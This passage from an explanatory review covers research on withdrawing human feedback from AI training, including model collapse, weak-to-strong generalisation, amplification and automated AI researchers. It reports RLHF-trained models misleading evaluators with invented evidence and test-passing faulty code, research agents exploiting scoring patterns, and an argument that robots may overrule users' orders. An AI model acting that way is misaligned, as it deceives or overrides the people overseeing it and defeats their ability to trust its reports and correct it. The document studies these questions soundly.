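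Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a larger scale. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels are better. The reward model of Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

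The method can't find a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes only poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing when it labeled which of two poems was better. A company with an unusual refund policy would have the same problem, because the model can't work out the policy by making its labels coherent. Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

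*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many rules can fit a few known labels, and coherence favours the one that is simplest relative to the pretrained model. The paper calls the whole training process semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels uses no known labels.

### Model collapse and fresh human data

Human data can also disappear from the text that models learn to imitate. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned of model collapse, in which models gradually degrade as each generation learns from the output of earlier ones.

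Errors can build up when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 1,000 real measurements, with an expected squared error of v. It then generates 1,000 heights, and a second model learns only from those. The second model inherits the first one's error and adds its own sampling error, so its expected squared error is 2v. After ten generations it is 10v, and it keeps growing.

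Now suppose each model learns from the real measurements and everything generated so far. The batch for generation k makes up only 1/k of the data and adds only v/k² to the error. The total is

v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds v·π²/6, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply to the warnings with the same distinction. They found that collapse occurs if generated data replaces real data, but not if the two accumulate.

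In the second version of the example, real measurements make up 10 per cent of the data after ten generations and 1 per cent after 100, yet the error stays within its limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) therefore argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It concludes that models trained on a mix of real and generated data still collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models are generally affected more if the generated data differs a lot from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a share of generated data as small as 0.1 per cent can halt progress.

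Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether the error grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether more data still reduces it. Suppose a fixed 10 per cent of the heights come from a model that overestimates by 2 centimetres. The average will be 0.2 centimetres too high no matter how much data a developer collects. If the share is 0.1 per cent, the error also stops shrinking, but at only 0.002 centimetres, which hardly matters for most purposes.

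The most recent theory also shows a sharp difference between using some human data and using none. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable if each generation learns only from the last. Larger samples only delay it, and it takes four times as much data to double the number of generations before collapse. Keeping even 1 per cent of real data prevents this. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work showing that regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse. These results don't give developers a minimum share of real data that works everywhere, because the minimum depends on how far the generated data is from the real data and how much error they can accept.

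These results mostly concern models that imitate everything an earlier model produced. Shafayat and colleagues note that it is still unclear how far the results apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores. Selection can help if the scores are accurate, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest studying what happens when people filter the generated data. Old human data can't show whether a model's newest behaviour is good. It mainly protects abilities the model already had, much as answers from earlier rounds restored the Llama 2 chat model's rhyming.

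## Models that outperform the people judging them

So far, developers have mostly withdrawn human feedback because it was expensive or because something cheaper seemed to judge well enough. But human feedback can also become less useful when a model's work is too difficult for people to judge. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, models take on harder tasks as AI advances, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks reliably does not improve. The speaker expects RLHF to start failing once the tasks are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

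### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

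The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming task had ten students with Python experience. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

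| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were correct hardly more often than before. In the first reading test, evaluators then did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

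After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In all three experiments, a developer who planned to end human checks at a certain approval rate would have come closer to ending them without the model improving.

### Problems with the experiment

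In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to major bugs. In the reading task, the training code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded.

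Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the restored text, the newer model was much less accurate, but its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The change of model or prompt therefore probably also mattered.

The original team replied that many training systems shorten long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with too little time to check it. The experiment is therefore relevant to judges who can't check the facts, but it provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF, where judges usually can check them.

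The replication also covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators, so it didn't test whether people judge the corrected model's answers any better. The programming result is somewhat stronger, although the code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions there too.

### Fewer but more careful judgements

In the reading task, the correct answers came from people who had worked in groups of three to five without a time limit. So people could judge these questions well, but not in three minutes. If time is the problem, a developer can ask for fewer judgements and allow more time for each.

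Paul Christiano proposed a way to train an agent with less feedback in a 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) developed the idea. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts but is still meant to do well on all of them. In one version, the attempts where it sees its reward are chosen at random, so it can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

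Suppose a careful evaluation takes two hours and the agent makes 1,000 attempts. Scoring all of them takes 2,000 hours, while a random tenth takes 200. If each attempt has the same probability p of being scored, a policy's expected total score on the scored attempts is p times its expected total on all attempts, so the best policy for the scored attempts is also the best overall. But an average based on 100 scores is about 3.2 times (√10) as uncertain as one based on 1,000, so an agent that ignored the other 900 attempts would learn slowly.

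The solution is to look for easy-to-obtain signals that predict the result of a careful evaluation. A cleaning robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts what a detailed inspection would find, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It can then learn from these signals on attempts that nobody inspects. Sweeping dirt under the rug would make the room look clean but wouldn't raise the inspection score, so a robot trained on inspection scores should learn to avoid it.

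Christiano's later Atari experiments followed a similar plan, but people spent only a few seconds on each judgement and gave them less often as training went on. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, each judgement can be much more thorough, and people judge a constant random share of episodes, so human checks continue through the late stages of training.

In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn and colleagues (2017) tested a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent received rewards in some settings but not in others. The agent inferred the goal in the unrewarded settings by treating its own earlier successes as demonstrations. This worked better than training a model to predict the reward directly. TraPO, a more recent related method, used labelled maths problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust.

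In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent learns when to ask for oversight, and a simulated human learns when to provide it. Oversight carries a penalty, so both do better if they use it only where it prevents harm. In safe situations, the rates of asking for and providing oversight fell from 40–50 per cent early in training to less than 10 per cent on average by the end. In risky situations, both rates ended at about 98 per cent or higher in all ten runs. But the simulation supplied the true consequences of each choice. A real overseer who can't recognise a risky action doesn't get that information, and more time may not help her.

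### Judging with help from earlier models

If people can't judge the work even with plenty of time, AI systems could help them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of this called iterated amplification, which trains a model to answer questions that a person couldn't answer alone.

1. A person takes a difficult question and breaks it into easier ones.
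2. Copies of the current model answer these.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

In one of the paper's tasks, a rule turns each number from 1 to 64 into another, and the model must find the result of applying the rule a given number of times, up to 64. Once the model has learned to apply the rule once, a person can answer a question about two applications by asking the model twice, using the first answer as the input to the second question. Once the model can do two applications at a time, the same method gives four, and after six doublings the model can do 64, without the person ever having to do more than split a question in half.

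The person's role shrinks in two ways. At first the model's answers are useless, so she answers what she can alone, but later she mainly coordinates. Also, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data. This second model needs fresh examples from her throughout training because the main model's answers keep changing.

Iterated amplification learned five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It used tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question into smaller ones, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers had chosen tasks that a program could split. The experiment therefore shows that the training process can be stable,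 but it didn't test whether people can break up a real task such as setting economic policy.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, people train simple agents with ordinary reward models, then use them to help judge a more capable agent. To judge a novel, for instance, a person might have one assistant summarise the plot and another follow how the characters develop. The approach assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is simpler than the task it helps to judge.

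With each generation, the person leaves more of the evaluation to assistants she trusts. This schedule withdraws human feedback as her trust grows, and her trust can grow faster than the assistants' accuracy, as with robot operators. She also has to make sure the assistants check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, nothing in training discourages a bad one.

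Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation adds errors to 2 per cent of evaluations and passes on a multiple c of the errors it inherits:

e_k = c·e_{k−1} + 2.

Suppose each generation of a model adds new errors at a rate of 2 per cent and inherits c times the previous generation's error rate. If c is 0.5, because later checks catch half of the inherited mistakes, the error rate never exceeds 4 per cent. If c is 1, it reaches 20 per cent after ten generations, and if c is 1.2, it reaches 52 per cent. The first generation's error rate is 2 per cent in all three cases, so measuring it would not distinguish them.

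The form of the help also matters, as the DeepMind fact-checking experiments showed when people relied too much on the AI's verdict.

### Learning from a weaker judge

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation tests how much a strong model can learn from poor labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on these weak labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling.

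The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the weak labels close the distance between the small model and the ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels. At a PGR of 0, it is as good as its supervisor, and at 1, it is as good as if it had been trained on correct labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a test on Amazon reviews from outside the small model's usual data. The small model's accuracy was 68.17 per cent, the student's was 68.60 and the ceiling was 72.15. The student therefore recovered 0.43 points of the 3.98-point gap, a PGR of 0.11. With RAVEN, a method that learns from three weak models, the student reached 71.14 per cent, a PGR of 0.75. With another way of combining three weak models, it reached 67.03 per cent, which was worse than a single weak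 supervisor and gave a PGR of −0.29.

A high PGR (performance gap recovered) can reflect a small improvement if the gap is narrow. RAVEN's PGR of 0.75 corresponded to a gain of 3.0 percentage points. Plain training on weak labels, with a stronger student and a wider gap, gained 4.6 points but had a PGR of only 0.50.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model comparable to GPT-2, they typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They recovered nearly 80 per cent when they also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even where these contradicted the labels. Results were much worse for a reward model that predicted people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers, which is the task closest to replacing human feedback. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

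One explanation for the gains is that the strong model has already learned the relevant abilities from text, so the labels only have to show it which ones to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this idea mathematically for reward models, using small two-layer networks.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the two models may have different knowledge, which would explain how a student with 60 per cent accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70 per cent and reach 75. If both models answer the same 42 out of 100 questions correctly, they answer 88 correctly between them, which leaves the student plenty of room to improve. If the student is right only on questions that the teacher also gets right, they answer only 70 correctly between them.

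A wide gap in ability can make supervision less effective. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were close in size than when a model with 1.5 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion. If this also holds for human supervisors, their labels will help less as the gap in ability grows.

Weak supervision can already reduce the need for human labels on tasks that people can judge. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30 per cent of the human preferences in four online forums, then labelled the rest to train models up to 28 times its size. An automatic judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting models. It preferred the trained models' answers 56.6 per cent of the time when training gave more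 weight to labels the small model was confident about, and 53.9 per cent of the time when training used human labels. The human labels had hardly helped, so they were a weak baseline.

Training can also withdraw weak supervision one question at a time. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question, and uses the weak supervisor's label only when the classifier predicts that it can't. A classifier trained on one set of science questions transferred to some extent to other subjects and difficulty levels.

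A small model supervising GPT-4 is an imperfect stand-in for people supervising a more capable model. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will have read a great deal of human writing, so it may reproduce people's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 reproduced a small model's. Today's models have also seen many examples of people doing these tasks well, which makes those abilities easier to bring out than abilities no person has. Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge.

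### Automated researchers work on weak supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes AI agents that searched for better ways to learn from weak labels. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best result on test data was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. One of the four methods trained the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one, so this form of AI assistance scored no higher than 0.23 on this test.

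Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, training models and sharing their findings. This amounted to 800 hours of research and cost about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, but the weak model chooses B. If the weak model is right on 60 per cent of such examples, the probability of A falls to

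(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

so the method still favours A. If the weak model is right on 90 per cent, the probability falls to 0.21 and the method favours B.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could check their score on the test data as often as they liked, and some exploited patterns in the scoring or the data instead of improving weak supervision. Tests on new data are more informative. The best method also worked on maths and code, while another worked on maths but failed on code. When the researchers tried the method from the example on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They think they may have failed to draw out the model's knowledge, because they prompted it only for an immediate choice between two answers.

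A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The agents' methods outperformed ideas from 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published on the failure in question. The paper cautions that the approach worked on problems with automatic measures of success and may not carry over to research that is hard to evaluate. The same limit applies to the work on weak supervision, because the agents need correct answers to check whether a method works.

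### When a robot should overrule its user

Someone who can't reliably judge a model's work may also give it poor instructions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show mathematically that a robot can then serve its user better by sometimes not following orders. In their model, the user knows what she values and the robot doesn't. She gives an order at each step, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate her preferences. She usually orders the best action but makes mistakes, with

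P(she orders a) ∝ e^(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the value of action a to her and β measures how error-prone she is. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value divided by β.

Suppose a person orders a robot to take one of two actions, the better action is worth 2 points more than the other, and β, the noise in her choices, is 2. She then orders the better action 73 per cent of the time. A robot that always obeys loses 2 points in the other 27 per cent of cases, or 0.54 points per order on average. A robot that has learned her preferences avoids this loss by choosing the better action every time. If β is 4, she orders the better action only 62 per cent of the time, so the robot can gain 0.76 points per order by learning her preferences, but it needs more orders to learn them.

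Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that always obeying is optimal only if the user makes no mistakes. As the robot learns, it follows fewer of the user's mistaken orders, until it obeys only when she is right.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of a person's preferences includes everything she cares about. Suppose a car can take routes of 20, 25 or 30 minutes, and she orders the 25-minute route because it avoids an icy hill. If the car's model includes only travel time, it can account for a preference for the fastest or slowest route, but not the middle one. The car therefore treats her order as a mistake and takes the icy route.

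In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the user cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to at first, but eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few, and conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

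"Should Robots be Obedient?" describes two schedules for withdrawing obedience. The robot either follows orders with a probability that falls towards zero, or obeys every order for a fixed period and then starts to use its own judgement. During the fixed period, it can test its model of the person's preferences by checking whether the model could explain each order on its own. If it can't explain a substantial share of them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved the results when the model lacked relevant features and did no harm when it had them all.

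Even a robot that overrules its user's orders still needs them to learn what she wants. The argument therefore supports reducing her control over individual actions, but not ending her feedback.

### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals differ on why human judgement is weak. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning suits tasks that people can judge well but don't have time to judge often. Recursive reward modelling is for tasks they couldn't judge alone even with more time. Burns and colleagues expect human labels to stay poor, but think a strong model can still learn from them what people want. Dropping human labels altogether makes sense only if there is a better source of feedback, such as the measured results that Silver and Sutton favour or, in unsupervised elicitation, the model's own knowledge.

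A developer can compare these explanations on tasks with known answers. Suppose people judge 60 of 100 answers correctly when they spend three minutes on each. If they get 90 right with two hours each, it makes sense to ask for fewer and longer judgements. If the extra time raises their score only to 65, but evidence gathered by another model raises it to 85, they need help more than time. If neither helps much, the developer can either learn from the weak labels or drop them, depending on whether the 40 mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern that a strong model would also learn.

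These tests work for questions of fact. For questions about what people want, there may be no correct answer apart from their own judgement. A medical model may predict more accurately than a patient how likely a treatment is to work, but it still needs her to say whether she would accept the side effects.
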